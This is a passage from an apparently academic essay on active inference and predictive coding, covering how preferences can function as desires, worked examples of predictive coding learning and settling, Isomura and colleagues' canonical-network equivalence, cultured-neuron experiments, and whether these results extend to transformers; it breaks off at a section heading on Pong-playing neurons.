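What people want can also differ from what they expect over longer periods. Yon and colleagues point out that people with drug addictions can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. Holton, in a review of Clark's book *Surfing Uncertainty*, observes that a desire can be strong even when the expectation of success is very low, and sometimes because it is low. A child who is bad at mathematics may keep wanting to be good at it. If a single prediction serves as both her estimate of her ability and her ambition,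 lowering the estimate also lowers the ambition.

The one-state view still has defenders, including Krupnik (2025), who argues in *Born to act* that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. He defines desire as a chain of inferences that begins with the agent's general emotional state and ends with how much precision to give each course of action. This kind of account must explain what adjusts the precision. Junker and colleagues warn that if the agent adjusts precision as it sees fit, the theory has reintroduced desire without acknowledging it.

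### Preferences that evidence does not revise

Junker and colleagues argue that both sides have confused two theories. The stubborn predictions appear in models like the one of the bending arm. In models like the one of the rat in the maze, preferences are separate from forecasts, so the agent can act without believing anything false.

In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) address the worry that active inference conflicts with everyday talk of beliefs and desires because its mathematics has no term for a desire. According to Junker and colleagues, their answer is that parts of the expected free energy formula play exactly this role. Friston's position seems to have moved in the same direction. In 2020 he and his co-authors claimed that desires and predictions do not essentially differ. In a 2026 paper that proposes a way to measure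 agency in AI systems, Friston and colleagues state that active inference preserves the Humean distinction between beliefs and desires, with preferences as the desires.

Calling these states "preferences" does not settle whether they function as desires, because a 2022 textbook co-written by Friston also describes them as beliefs about what the agent will do and encounter. A "belief" in this technical sense can have either direction of fit, depending on how the agent uses it.

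Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue but lives in a world where everything is blue. As it explores, it learns to expect blue everywhere, but its preference for red does not change. Suppose a door appears, and the agent puts the chance of finding red behind it at 0.1. The table gives the expected free energy of each choice for this agent and for a second agent with the same beliefs that prefers blue. Both agents give their favourite colour a preference of 0.99.

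| Agent | Stay where everything is blue | Go through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers red | 4.61 | 3.82 |
| Prefers blue | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The agent that prefers red favours opening the door, although it expects to find more blue there. The other agent favours staying. Both would learn the same amount from opening the door, so only their preferences can explain the difference. These preferences behave like desires because they combine with beliefs to produce action, can differ between agents with the same beliefs, and persist when an agent discovers that the world does not match them. The example also meets Holton's objection, since the first agent pursues an outcome it thinks unlikely.

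The result depends on keeping the preference separate from the evidence. In 2021, Sajid and colleagues published a method by which an active inference agent learns from experience to prefer whatever it observes most often. Junker and colleagues compare it to a visitor who orders at random in an Italian village, happens to eat spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that they like spaghetti. With this method, the agent in the blue world would come to prefer blue and would lose its reason to open the door. In the simulations by Sajid and colleagues, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out the obstacles. Their preferences had the direction of fit of a belief because they had come to reflect what the agents had already observed.

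Desires can still change, as when a person learns that the water is unsafe, but they must do so by some rule other than fitting the evidence about what usually happens. Junker and colleagues note that most active inference models do not specify this rule. The models therefore contain desire-like states without explaining where desires come from. They also fall short of the original aim of explaining the mind by prediction alone.

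A successful model also does not show that a brain stores preferences separately. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, makes the general point that a model can capture a phenomenon mathematically without identifying the mechanism behind it.

### What a desire would require in a network

The argument implies that a desire-like state in an artificial neural network must both be insulated from correction by data and steer action. Insulation alone is not enough, because an agent with an unshakeable belief that everything around it is already red would ignore the evidence just as firmly as the agent that prefers red, but would stay where it was.

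Training a network on prediction does not by itself insulate its predictions from correction by evidence, because every error shifts the weights towards the data, much as evidence corrects a belief. Once training ends, the weights are fixed and new data cannot correct them. This does not make everything stored in them a desire, since they also store what the network has learned about the world.

The useful comparison is therefore between patterns of activity in the running network. In the network that steers a boat, the activity representing the boat's position should change whenever the sensors show that the boat has drifted. A desire to reach the harbour would be activity that stays the same when the boat drifts and makes the network steer back.

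## How do predictive coding networks learn, and where would a goal sit in them?

To train a predictive coding network, a program holds the output units at chosen values while the rest of the network adjusts to them. This makes these networks a natural place to look for fixed activity that other things adjust to.

### Settling before learning

Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, showed how a predictive coding network can learn from labelled examples. The network's value units hold its current activity. Each value unit has an error unit, which holds the difference between that activity and the value that the neighbouring layer predicts for it. Each layer predicts the next one on the way from the input to the answer, whereas in Rao and Ballard's model of the visual cortex, predictions travel from the higher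 layers down towards the image.

For each training example, the program does three things:

1. It fixes the input units at the input and the output units at the correct answer.
2. It lets the hidden units, which lie in between, change their activity until the total squared prediction error stops falling.
3. It changes each weight in proportion to the activity at one end of the connection multiplied by the error at the other end.

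The quantity that falls in step 2 is

E = ½ Σ ( x_l − W_l f(x_{l−1}) )²

where x_l is the activity of layer l, W_l stands for the weights leading into that layer, f is the curve that each unit applies, and the sum runs over every layer after the input. Step 3 reduces the same quantity by changing the weights.

Neuroscientists are interested in this method because step 3 is local, and a connection in the brain can probably respond only to the cells at its two ends. In backpropagation, the change to a weight depends on activity in all the later layers. Rosenbaum (2022) explains in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* that this is one reason many researchers doubt that the brain uses backpropagation directly.

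The smallest example has one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit, all linear. The input is 1, both weights are 0.5 and the correct output is 1. Before settling, the hidden activity is 0.5, exactly as the input predicts, so the hidden error is 0. The hidden unit predicts an output of 0.25, so the output error is 0.75. Raising the hidden activity shrinks the output error but creates a hidden error. The activity settles when the hidden error equals the output error times the second weight. At that point the hidden activity is 0.8, the hidden error is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the output error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The total squared error has fallen from 0.5625 to 0.45. The change to the first weight is then proportional to 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, and the change to the second to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

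Backpropagation leaves the hidden unit at 0.5 and uses the original output error of 0.75. It multiplies this error by the hidden activity to get the change to the second weight, and by the second weight and the input to get the change to the first weight. Both changes are 0.375.

### When the two methods agree

If a network already gives the right answer, there is no error to spread, and neither predictive coding nor backpropagation changes the weights. If it is nearly right, the hidden units' activity hardly changes during settling, and the two methods make nearly the same weight changes.

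Whittington and Bogacz found that a designer can also force agreement by giving the output error less influence. Their model divides each error by a variance, which was 1 in the example above. The last row of the table shows the result of setting the output variance to 100 and multiplying the weight changes by 100 to offset their smaller size.

| Method | Hidden activity | Change to first weight | Change to second weight |
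|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Predictive coding | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Predictive coding, output variance 100 | 0.504 | 0.374 | 0.377 |

They tested both settings on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using networks with two hidden layers of 600 units. These networks and one trained by backpropagation all ended with an error of 1.7% to 1.8% on digits they had not trained on.

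Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley later extended the approximation from simple stacks of layers to arbitrary computation graphs, which cover most of the designs engineers use. They held each prediction at the value it had before the network settled. In the example, this gives exactly 0.375 for both weights.

### What settling may gain

In these studies, researchers treated the movement of the hidden units as a nuisance and looked for ways to suppress it. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that this movement is an advantage. Under the principle they call prospective configuration, the network first finds the activity it should have after learning, then changes its weights to make that activity permanent.

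They illustrate it with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should expect less sound in future but just as much smell. Suppose that one hidden unit links the sight of the river to both expectations and that every weight is 1, so the network predicts 1 for both sound and smell. The correct values are 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

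Backpropagation weakens the connection between the sight and the hidden unit, which both predictions share. After a small update, the predicted smell has fallen half as far as the predicted sound, even though the predicted smell was correct. If the network settles before the update, the hidden unit first drops from 1 to 0.67. This creates an error of 0.33 at the smell, so the update also strengthens the connection to the smell. After this update, the predicted smell has fallen only a seventh as far as the predicted sound.

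Song and colleagues measure this effect with target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the output change that would reach the target and the output change that learning produces. A value of 1 means the outputs move straight towards the target. In the bear's network, target alignment is 0.99 with settling and 0.89 with backpropagation.

In experiments by Song and colleagues, networks that settled before updating their weights learned faster than networks trained with backpropagation, both in a 15-layer image classifier and when they updated their weights after every example. They also forgot less when they alternated between two tasks, did better with little data, and collected more reward in three classic reinforcement learning problems. Song and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so a badly chosen rate for backpropagation does not explain the difference.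 But most of the networks were small, and settling takes a lot of computation.

*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) explains when to expect the benefit. In linear networks, settling divides the original output error by a quantity that depends on the weights. In the one-unit example, that quantity is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, so the settled error is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. In larger networks, the same operation partly cancels the distortion that the weights introduce when an update to one layer affects several outputs. The benefit should therefore be greatest where that distortion is worst, in deep, narrow or already trained networks, and simulations matched this prediction. The cancellation is complete only under special conditions, although for a single training example a designer can guarantee it by giving each layer its own learning rate.

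Settling can also reduce accuracy, depending on how it is done. *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) trained simple fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Standard predictive coding reached 41.67% accuracy, compared with 51.01% for backpropagation. Changing the order in which the layers settle raised predictive coding's accuracy to 51.44%.

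### How far these networks scale

*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (Salvatori and Forasassi, 2026) reports that performance usually degrades beyond about seven layers, because the errors stay near the output and the early layers receive almost no signal. This may happen because each hidden error is the next layer's error times a weight, as in the one-unit example. In a long chain with weights of 0.5, the error nine layers back from the output would be 0.2% of the output error. Backpropagation has a similar problem, but engineers have standard remedies for it, some of which are hard to combine with settling.

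In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers. They scaled each layer's contribution according to the network's width and depth so that activity neither vanished nor exploded. E still became very steep in some directions and almost flat in others, which slowed settling. Their networks took as many settling steps as they had hidden layers, and did worse with a single step.

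The 128-layer networks reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST after five passes through the data, and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, after fewer than 15. Whittington and Bogacz had reached 98% on MNIST with two hidden layers. The results show that very deep predictive coding networks can learn, but these tasks are too easy to show whether the extra depth helps.

*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reports the largest image test so far. ImageNet contains 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The ten-layer network failed to include the right category among its five best guesses for 13.23% of the test images, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. Earlier predictive coding networks had got no further than Tiny ImageNet, which has a thirteenth as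 many images and a fifth as many categories.

Kerjan and colleagues nudged the outputs slightly towards the correct answer instead of fixing them there. They let the network settle, nudged the outputs slightly away, let it settle again, and changed the weights according to the difference between the two settled states. Nudging and fixing worked about equally well on an easier set of photographs, but nudging was clearly better on a reduced version of ImageNet. As the nudge shrinks, the weight changes become those of backpropagation, so the ImageNet result shows that a predictive coding network can approximate backpropagation at this scale. It is not evidence for the advantages that Song and colleagues claim, because those depend on letting the hidden units move a long way.

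Salvatori and Forasassi join the last hidden layer of a small network to the first instead of stacking many layers. Activity circulates, so the effective depth depends on how long the network settles. Their best version reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72.38% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier predictive coding networks in their comparison were much larger and reached 92.47% and 70.90%.

A circular network also solved 85.7% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles on the first attempt. It solved 99.3% when it attempted 1,024 versions of each puzzle, with the digits relabelled, and kept the answer with the highest confidence. A simpler version of the network took longer to settle when a puzzle needed a longer chain of deduction.

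Salvatori and Forasassi also trained circular language models with 8.7 million parameters, tiny by current standards. On two collections of text, the models had perplexities of 12.96 and 110.83. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Equivalent networks trained with a standard method for circular designs did slightly worse, at 13.33 and 112.59.

### Prediction and error units that nobody designed

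In all these networks, the designer decides which units carry predictions and which carry errors. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) asked whether this arrangement could arise by itself. They used recurrent networks, in which units send signals to one another and activity at one moment affects activity at the next. Each network had 784 units, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and received images of handwritten digits in numerical order, with 0 following 9.

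The training program penalised only the size of the total input to each unit, as a stand-in for the energy that brain cells use to fire and pass signals. Because the connections from the pixels were fixed and could not be weakened, the networks could lower this penalty only by learning to cancel the incoming signal with signals of their own. To do that in time, they had to predict the next digit.

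Ten trained networks did so, and their cancelling signals became more accurate as a sequence went on. On average, about 17 units in each network came to behave as prediction units, mostly near the edges of the image, where the pixels are nearly always black. Other units came to behave as error units, responding differently when a wrong digit broke the sequence. When Ali and colleagues disabled the prediction units, the networks kept cancelling the same blurred average of all the digits, and their accuracy no longer improved as the sequence went on.

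The network's learning to predict is less surprising than it may seem. A unit's total input is the pixel's signal plus the signals from other units, so it is smallest when those other signals exactly cancel the pixel's. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty becomes a prediction error after a change of sign. The division of labour between units is more interesting, because neither the penalty nor the wiring required it.

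Later work extends the approach to more realistic settings. *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model* (Zhang, Chitic and Bohté, 2025) applies it to units that communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. In *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* (Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann, 2025), a network received a series of views of a scene, together with signals about each coming eye movement, and learned to predict and cancel what the next view would show.

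These networks became organised around prediction without being instructed to predict. But they could not act in response to their inputs, and the energy penalty was part of the training program. Researchers looked for and found units that represent digits and errors. The experiments provide no evidence of a unit that represents saving energy as a goal.

### Where a goal would sit

After training, a program normally fixes only the input of a predictive coding network. Given an input of 1, the one-unit example settles with its hidden unit at 0.5, its output at 0.25 and every error at zero. Whittington and Bogacz show that the errors in their networks generally settle to zero in this mode, and that the settled values match those an ordinary network with the same weights would compute in a single pass. With no target and no error left to reduce, any reason for saying that the predictive coding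 network has a goal in this mode applies equally to the ordinary one.

Suppose that a designer treats the input as an action and the output as its result, and wants a result of 1. If the designer fixes both the action and the output at 1, the hidden unit settles at 0.8 as before, and the errors of 0.3 and 0.6 remain. (*Sheaf Cohomology of Linear Predictive Coding Networks* (2025) gives a general method for separating the error that settling can remove from the error that it can't.) If the designer fixes only the output, the hidden unit settles at 2 and the action at 4. Both errors disappear, because 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, so settling has found the action that produces the desired result. Whittington and Bogacz ran a small network backwards in much the same way to infer an input from an output, although their inputs were not actions.

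The fixed output now has both marks of a desire, since it does not change in response to evidence and it steers the action. But during training, the same output unit fixed at the same value represents a correct answer, and the weights change so that the network's predictions fit it. Someone outside the network chooses the value in both cases, and whether it works as evidence or as a goal depends on what the designer leaves free to change.

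Networks that control their own actions still need a source for this value. *Active Predictive Coding* (Rao, Gklezakos and Sathish, 2022) describes a network that learns a model of the world at several levels of detail and uses it for both perception and planning. Its hypernetwork, a network whose output sets up another network, generates functions that predict the next state and functions that choose actions. *Active Sensing with Predictive Coding and Uncertainty Minimization* (2023) points out that Rao and his co-workers train the action-choosing part by reinforcement learning, so a reward defines success, rather than prediction error alone.

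A recent version, described in *Multi-Modal Natural Intelligence through Active Predictive Coding* (Duan, Sathish and colleagues, 2026), navigates to desired locations in a complex environment. It can also infer the goal of a spoken or written sentence and carry it out. The network forms its own representation of that goal, although the goal comes from the person who produced the sentence.

Ororbia and Mali (2022), in *Active Predicting Coding*, built a controller for simulated robots entirely from predictive coding circuits, without backpropagation. A motor circuit chooses the movements, and a policy circuit estimates how much reward they will bring. The reward comes from two further circuits:

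- A world model predicts what the robot will observe after each movement. The larger its error, the higher the reward, which encourages the robot to explore.
- A "prior" circuit predicts the next observation from the current one, having learned from recordings of successful attempts at the task. The larger its error, the lower the reward, which encourages the robot to keep to the course that a successful attempt would take.

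The prior circuit's prediction is a goal in the active inference sense, because the robot learns to make it true. This goal is separate from the robot's forecasts. As the robot practises, the world model keeps learning from what happens, while the prior circuit only supplies part of the reward. Whoever made the recordings determined the goal's content. The designers defined which states count as success, and the motor circuit rehearses the robot's own attempts only if they reached one of those states.

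The simulated arm lifted a block in 96.5% of attempts and put a can in its place in 94.0%. A reinforcement learning method that also used demonstrations succeeded in 63.5% and 51.5% of attempts, respectively. A recurrent network that only copied demonstrations succeeded every time at both tasks, so the results do not show that the arm needed its own goal to do well.

The motor circuit computes the arm's movements from current and recent observations, without input from the prior circuit, which affects behaviour only through the reward during training. If someone replaced the prior circuit in a trained robot with one trained on a different task, the arm would keep doing the old task until further training changed the motor circuit.

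## Does every neural network that minimises a cost perform active inference?

Engineers build predictive coding networks to reduce prediction errors. In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) argue that many other networks do something equivalent without being designed to. They show that, for one class of simple networks, the cost the network minimises has the same form as variational free energy. They also claim, much more broadly, that any neural network that minimises a cost can be viewed as performing variational Bayesian inference under some prior beliefs. The first claim follows from the equations of those simple networks, but the second relies on a theorem from statistics that guarantees less than the claim suggests.

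### Three assumptions

The narrow claim concerns what Isomura and colleagues call canonical neural networks, which they derive by simplifying realistic models of brain cells. They make three assumptions:

1. The units' activity and the weights both change by gradient descent on one shared cost, L, which means that each shifts in the direction that lowers L.
2. The network has two layers. Units in the middle layer receive sensory inputs and also the layer's own activity from a moment earlier. Units in the output layer choose actions that affect the world. The activity of each unit settles at a sigmoid function of its total input, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
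3. A signal called a modulator, comparable to dopamine in the brain, adjusts learning in the output layer after a delay, when the results of earlier actions have become apparent.

### From a unit's activity to Bayes' rule

The argument starts from the equation for the units' activity and works backwards to a cost. Consider a single unit with activity x and total input u. Its activity stops changing when x equals the sigmoid of u. Integrating the equation for the activity gives a quantity that is lowest at exactly that point:

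L = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) − x u

Now take the flash at the window again, with probabilities of 0.4 for "storm and flash" and 0.1 for "no storm and flash". If q is the observer's belief in a storm, the free energy is

F = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) − q ln 0.4 − (1 − q) ln 0.1

Apart from a constant, this is L with q in place of x and ln(0.4/0.1), or 1.386, in place of u. A unit with an input of 1.386 settles at 0.8, the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

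The unit could receive this input through a connection from a flash detector with a weight of 2.773 and a firing threshold of −1.386, here meaning a constant added to the input. Without a flash, the total input is −1.386 and the unit settles at 0.2, which is again the correct posterior. If storms were rarer, with a prior probability of 0.2, the threshold would have to be −2.773, and a flash would bring the unit to 0.5. The weight therefore acts as a belief about how storms and flashes are related, and part of the threshold acts as a prior.

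The same cost also gives a rule for changing the weights. The rule has a Hebbian term, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together, and a homeostatic term, which weakens it when the receiving unit is active. The terms balance when the weight reflects how often the input is active while the receiving unit is. Isomura and colleagues repeat this matching for the whole network, using a POMDP in which every state, observation and decision is 0 or 1. The match becomes exact only after many observations, because it leaves out terms that matter less as observations accumulate.

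| In the network | In the POMDP |
|---|---|
| Activity of the middle layer | Belief about the hidden state |
| Activity of the output layer | Belief about which decision to take |
| Weights | Beliefs about how states produce observations, how states change and which decisions suit them |
| Initial weights | Prior beliefs about those relationships |
| Adjustable part of the thresholds | Prior beliefs about states and decisions |
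| Modulator | Risk |

Deriving a cost from a network's activity requires very few assumptions about the network. Isomura (2024), in *Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence*, replaces the weighted sum of inputs with an arbitrary function and derives a cost in the same way. This works because the derivation treats earlier activity as given, so each step minimises only the cost at that moment.

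The most demanding part of the first assumption is that learning must minimise the same cost as activity. Isomura and colleagues point out that one can construct a shared cost for any network trained long enough, by adding a cost for recent activity to a different cost for earlier learning. They call the existence of this shared cost a "mathematical truism". But they also note that a network whose two costs do not match will be biased in what it infers and learns. The result is therefore substantial only for networks whose two costs match.

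### Blaming past decisions for present risk

A canonical network learns which decisions suit which situations, whereas the rat in the maze chose its moves by comparing what it predicted each would bring. The modulator, Γ, indicates how well things are going on a scale from 0 (good) to 1 (bad). In the output layer, the learning rule multiplies the Hebbian term by 1 − 2Γ, so the network strengthens the connections that produced its earlier decisions when Γ is below 0.5 and weakens them when Γ is above 0.5.

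To derive this rule from Bayesian inference, Isomura and colleagues had to give the POMDP an unusual link, which they call "fictive", through which the present risk determines past decisions. In reality, past decisions affect the present risk. If the risk is low, the generative model assumes that the agent drew its past decisions from its preferred policy. If the risk is high, the model assumes that they came from an opposite policy, in which each decision's probability is inversely proportional to its usual one.

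Suppose the preferred policy turns left at a junction with a probability of 0.8 and right with a probability of 0.2. Normalising the inverses of these probabilities, 1.25 and 5, gives the opposite policy, which turns left with a probability of 0.2 and right with a probability of 0.8. If an agent turns left and then runs into trouble, it attributes the turn to the opposite policy and counts it as evidence that the preferred policy turns left less often. Over many such episodes, the agent learns to avoid decisions that precede high risk. It does this by evaluating its past decisions, without calculating the expected free energy of any plan.

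Isomura and colleagues describe their risk as a simplified form of expected free energy. They leave out ambiguity by assuming that observations identify the hidden state precisely, so the network has no counterpart to the rat's reason for choosing a working cue over a broken one. They also say that the prior preference is implicit in the risk function, which can be any function. The equivalence therefore shows how a network could learn to pursue a goal that someone supplies through Γ, but not where that goal comes from.

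### The maze simulations

Isomura and colleagues tested the idea in simulated mazes. The agent started at the left and had to reach the right edge within 20,000 steps. Its inputs showed whether each of the 11 × 11 cells around it was path or wall. Each decision was a sequence of four moves (up, down, left or right), which gave 4⁴ = 256 options. After a set period, the agent received a risk of 0 if it had moved a certain distance to the right, 0.45 if it had moved right by less than that, and 0.55 if it had not moved right.

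At first the agent moved at random and failed to reach the edge in time. During 100 training sessions, it learned to get there efficiently. When the researchers removed the delay from the modulation, the agent was much more likely to fail.

They then changed the thresholds that correspond to prior beliefs about decisions. With equal priors, each of the 256 options has a probability of about 0.0039, so the agent has a 25% chance of moving right first. Lowering the prior for each rightward option to 0.0023 reduces this chance to about 15%, and raising the prior to 0.0055 increases the chance to about 35%. In 20 random mazes, the agents with the higher prior did better early in training. Later, these agents were too inclined to move right, even when a wall was in the way.

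The researchers also estimated the priors from a network's activity, built a copy with those priors and used it to predict how the original would learn in new mazes. The predictions matched the original's failure rates. However, the researchers had built the original to satisfy their assumptions and had given the copy the correct form of the risk function. The test shows that the method can recover priors from a canonical network, but not that other networks are canonical.

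The simulations also don't show whether the agent's goal was to reach the right edge, as Isomura and colleagues describe it, or to move right, which is what the risk depended on. Both descriptions fit the training equally well, as they did for the boat whose harbour always lay to the north.

### The complete class theorem

To extend their claim beyond canonical networks, Isomura and colleagues appeal to the complete class theorem, which goes back to work by the statistician Abraham Wald in 1947. A rule for making decisions under uncertainty is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. According to the theorem, under certain technical conditions, every admissible rule is the best choice given some set of prior beliefs.

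Admissibility is a low standard. A forecaster who always predicts a storm follows an admissible rule, because no other rule does as well when there is a storm. The rule is also optimal for someone who is already certain of a storm, so the theorem lets us describe the forecaster as a perfect Bayesian with an extreme prior, even though they ignore all the evidence.

The theorem applies only to admissible rules, and a network that minimises a cost may not follow one. Halfway through training, it may follow a rule that another rule beats in every situation. Isomura repeats the broad claim about any network that minimises its cost, but he states the theorem only for admissible rules, which he says correspond to "at least one" generative model.

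The words "at least one" create a further problem, because the same behaviour can fit many combinations of beliefs and preferences. Suppose two people each decide whether to shut a window. A storm would soak the carpet if the window were open, while shutting it needlessly makes the room stuffy, which both people count as a cost of 1. Anna gives a storm a probability of 0.2 and counts a wet carpet as a cost of 8. Ben gives a storm a probability of 0.8 and counts a wet carpet as a cost of 0.5. Their expected costs of leaving the window open and of shutting it are:

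Anna: 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 if open, 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if shut

Ben: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if open, 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 if shut

Both shut the window, since leaving it open is twice as costly for each of them. They will still agree after any new evidence they interpret the same way. A dark cloud, for example, multiplies the odds of a storm by the same factor for both, so their cost ratios stay equal. Nobody could tell from these choices whether a person fears storms or expects them. If a network's behaviour is the only evidence, the theorem likewise gives no way to separate what the network "believes" from what it "wants".

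Isomura and Friston (2020) already acknowledged part of this difficulty in *Reverse engineering neural networks to identify their cost functions*, where they called finding the Bayesian model behind a given cost "a more delicate problem" than showing that one exists. In the 2022 paper, Isomura and his co-authors deal with it by choosing a particular form of POMDP and matching it to a particular kind of network. Within that form, the network's structure determines the model, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer that form to another that fits the same behaviour.

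### Predicting how living neurons learn

A mapping between a network and a Bayesian model is more informative if it predicts something. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) concede in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* that the free energy principle can arguably describe any biological data, so finding a mapping does not validate it. They therefore set out to predict how cultured brain cells would learn.

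They grew cortical neurons from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes and used 32 of the electrodes to stimulate them. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random. Sixteen electrodes each copied the first source with 75% probability and the second with 25%, while the other 16 did the reverse. The task resembles following two speakers in a noisy room. Each session consisted of 256 stimuli, one per second, followed by about four minutes of rest. The researchers repeated the same session 100 times over about 14 hours.

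During training, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some mainly to the other. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in changing the connections between neurons reduced this specialisation, which suggests that it resulted from learning.

The researchers then modelled each culture as a single-layer canonical network. They estimated its thresholds and initial connection strengths from the first 10 sessions and calculated what should happen in sessions 11 to 100 if the network kept reducing its free energy. Across 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the researchers report predicting more than 80% of the responses in session 100.

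These predictions concern later sessions in recordings that already existed, and most of the control recordings came from an earlier study. Three details also make the agreement less impressive than the figures suggest:

- The 4% is a ratio of squared quantities. It corresponds to a typical error of up to 20% of the size of the connection strengths.
- The researchers did not measure the connections. They calculated the "observed" strengths from the neurons' responses, using the same formula that the theory uses to predict them.
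- They sorted the electrodes by which source they preferred on average over all 100 sessions, so the later data influenced which responses they set out to predict.

The prediction of the responses themselves is better evidence, because it could have been wrong. Comparing it with the prediction of a rival learning rule fitted to the same 10 sessions would show how much of its success is due to free energy minimisation.

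The theory also links a culture's excitability to its prior beliefs. In simulations, networks learned to separate the sources when their prior probability for a source being on was 0.5, the true value, but did poorly at 0.2 or 0.8. In the dish, the researchers lowered the neurons' excitability with diazepam and raised it with bicuculline. Both drugs impaired learning, as the theory predicts. But neurons might learn badly whenever a drug makes them much more or less excitable than usual, whether or not their excitability encodes prior beliefs.

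The neurons' activity did not affect the stimuli they received, unlike in the cultures that other researchers connected to the video game Pong. The experiment therefore tested the theory's account of perception and learning, but not the modulator, the fictive link or anything else that would make the process active inference.

### Adapting to prism glasses

*Transferring active inference to newly encountered prism-shifted environments* (Yoshihara and Isomura, 2026) returns to the topic of action, but only in simulation. People who put on glasses that shift their view sideways miss when they reach for things, but become nearly accurate again within about 10 attempts. When they take the glasses off, they briefly miss again.

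In the model, a hand moves on a 10 × 10 grid towards a target. After each move, the risk is 0.45 if the move brought the hand closer to the target and 0.55 otherwise. The researchers first trained 100 policies, one for each possible target position. A "transfer learner" keeps these policies fixed and learns only how much weight to give each one, whereas a "naive learner" has to change the policy itself. Both practised for 140 trials, then completed 30 trials with the target shown three cells away from its true position and 30 more without the shift.

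The transfer learners needed about five trials to adapt to the shift. Just after the shift began, they typically reached the target in 12% as many steps as the naive learners. When it ended, the transfer learners briefly missed again, as people do, but the naive learners did not, apparently because they had learned so little during the shift. The transfer learners failed to adapt when the shift exceeded four cells.

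The difference in speed comes from choosing among stored policies. The best policy's lead in evidence grows steadily, and the softmax function makes its weight relative to the others grow exponentially. If the lead over the closest rival grows by 0.5 each step, the rival's weight falls to e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the best policy's after 10 steps. The naive learner's error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so after 10 steps it is still a tenth of what it was after one.

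Yoshihara and Isomura designed the model to reproduce known facts about human adaptation, and they leave the comparison with new data to future work. They made no advance predictions like those made for later sessions in the culture experiment. They note that the fast learning comes from selecting among discrete policies. Any method that chooses quickly among ready-made policies should also learn fast, whether or not it minimises free energy. The goal again comes from outside, because the simulation uses the target's true position to calculate the risk.

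### Does the result cover transformers?

Most current language models are transformers, deep networks that process text in pieces called tokens. At each position, the attention mechanism scores the relevance of every token it can use, then converts the scores into weights with the softmax function. Engineers train the whole network by backpropagation to predict the next token, and then usually freeze its parameters.

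It is easy to find a free energy in such a network. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) proves in a few lines that attention weights are the only ones that minimise

F = Σ a_j E_j + (1/β) Σ a_j ln a_j

where a_j is the weight on token j, E_j is minus its score and β is a fixed scaling factor. With two tokens, this is the same calculation as for the single unit above, and a scaled score difference of 1.386 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) obtains an equivalent result when the rest of the network's activity stays fixed.

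But this quantity differs from the training loss, and the proof works for any scores. A transformer minimises the quantity exactly whether its weights are random or trained, and whether its prediction is right or wrong.

The first assumption behind the canonical result therefore fails. During training, the weights descend the prediction loss, but the activity comes from a single pass through the layers and does not descend that loss. One could still join the two costs, as the "mathematical truism" allows, but they would not match. There may also be no single quantity that the activity keeps lowering as it develops. *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Self-Attention Neural Networks* (2024) models an attention layer as a Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, with asymmetric connections. Hopfield networks with symmetric connections settle by descending an energy, but those with asymmetric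 connections may not.

The second assumption holds only partly for transformers. A transformer's output can affect the world, and the network receives its own earlier output as input, which is a kind of recurrence. But it has many layers, and most of its units do not follow a sigmoid curve. For networks with other curves, Isomura and colleagues say that some other generative model must apply, and they rely on the complete class theorem to guarantee that it exists. So only the broad claim covers transformers, and that claim is ambiguous about beliefs and preferences.

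The third assumption, delayed modulation, has a rough counterpart in the reinforcement learning of language models, where a reward arrives after the output and affects how the weights change. But backpropagation carries that signal through every layer, whereas the canonical rule is local except for the modulator, like the rule in predictive coding networks. Isomura and colleagues present such local rules as an alternative to backpropagation. Once a model's weights are frozen, there is no learning to modulate.

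Freezing would have a similar effect on a canonical network. The network could still update its beliefs about the present state, but its modulator, like the prior circuit of the simulated robot arm, influences decisions only through learning. A frozen maze network would therefore keep moving right even if moving left became the low-risk choice.

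## What did neurons trained by feedback to play Pong show?

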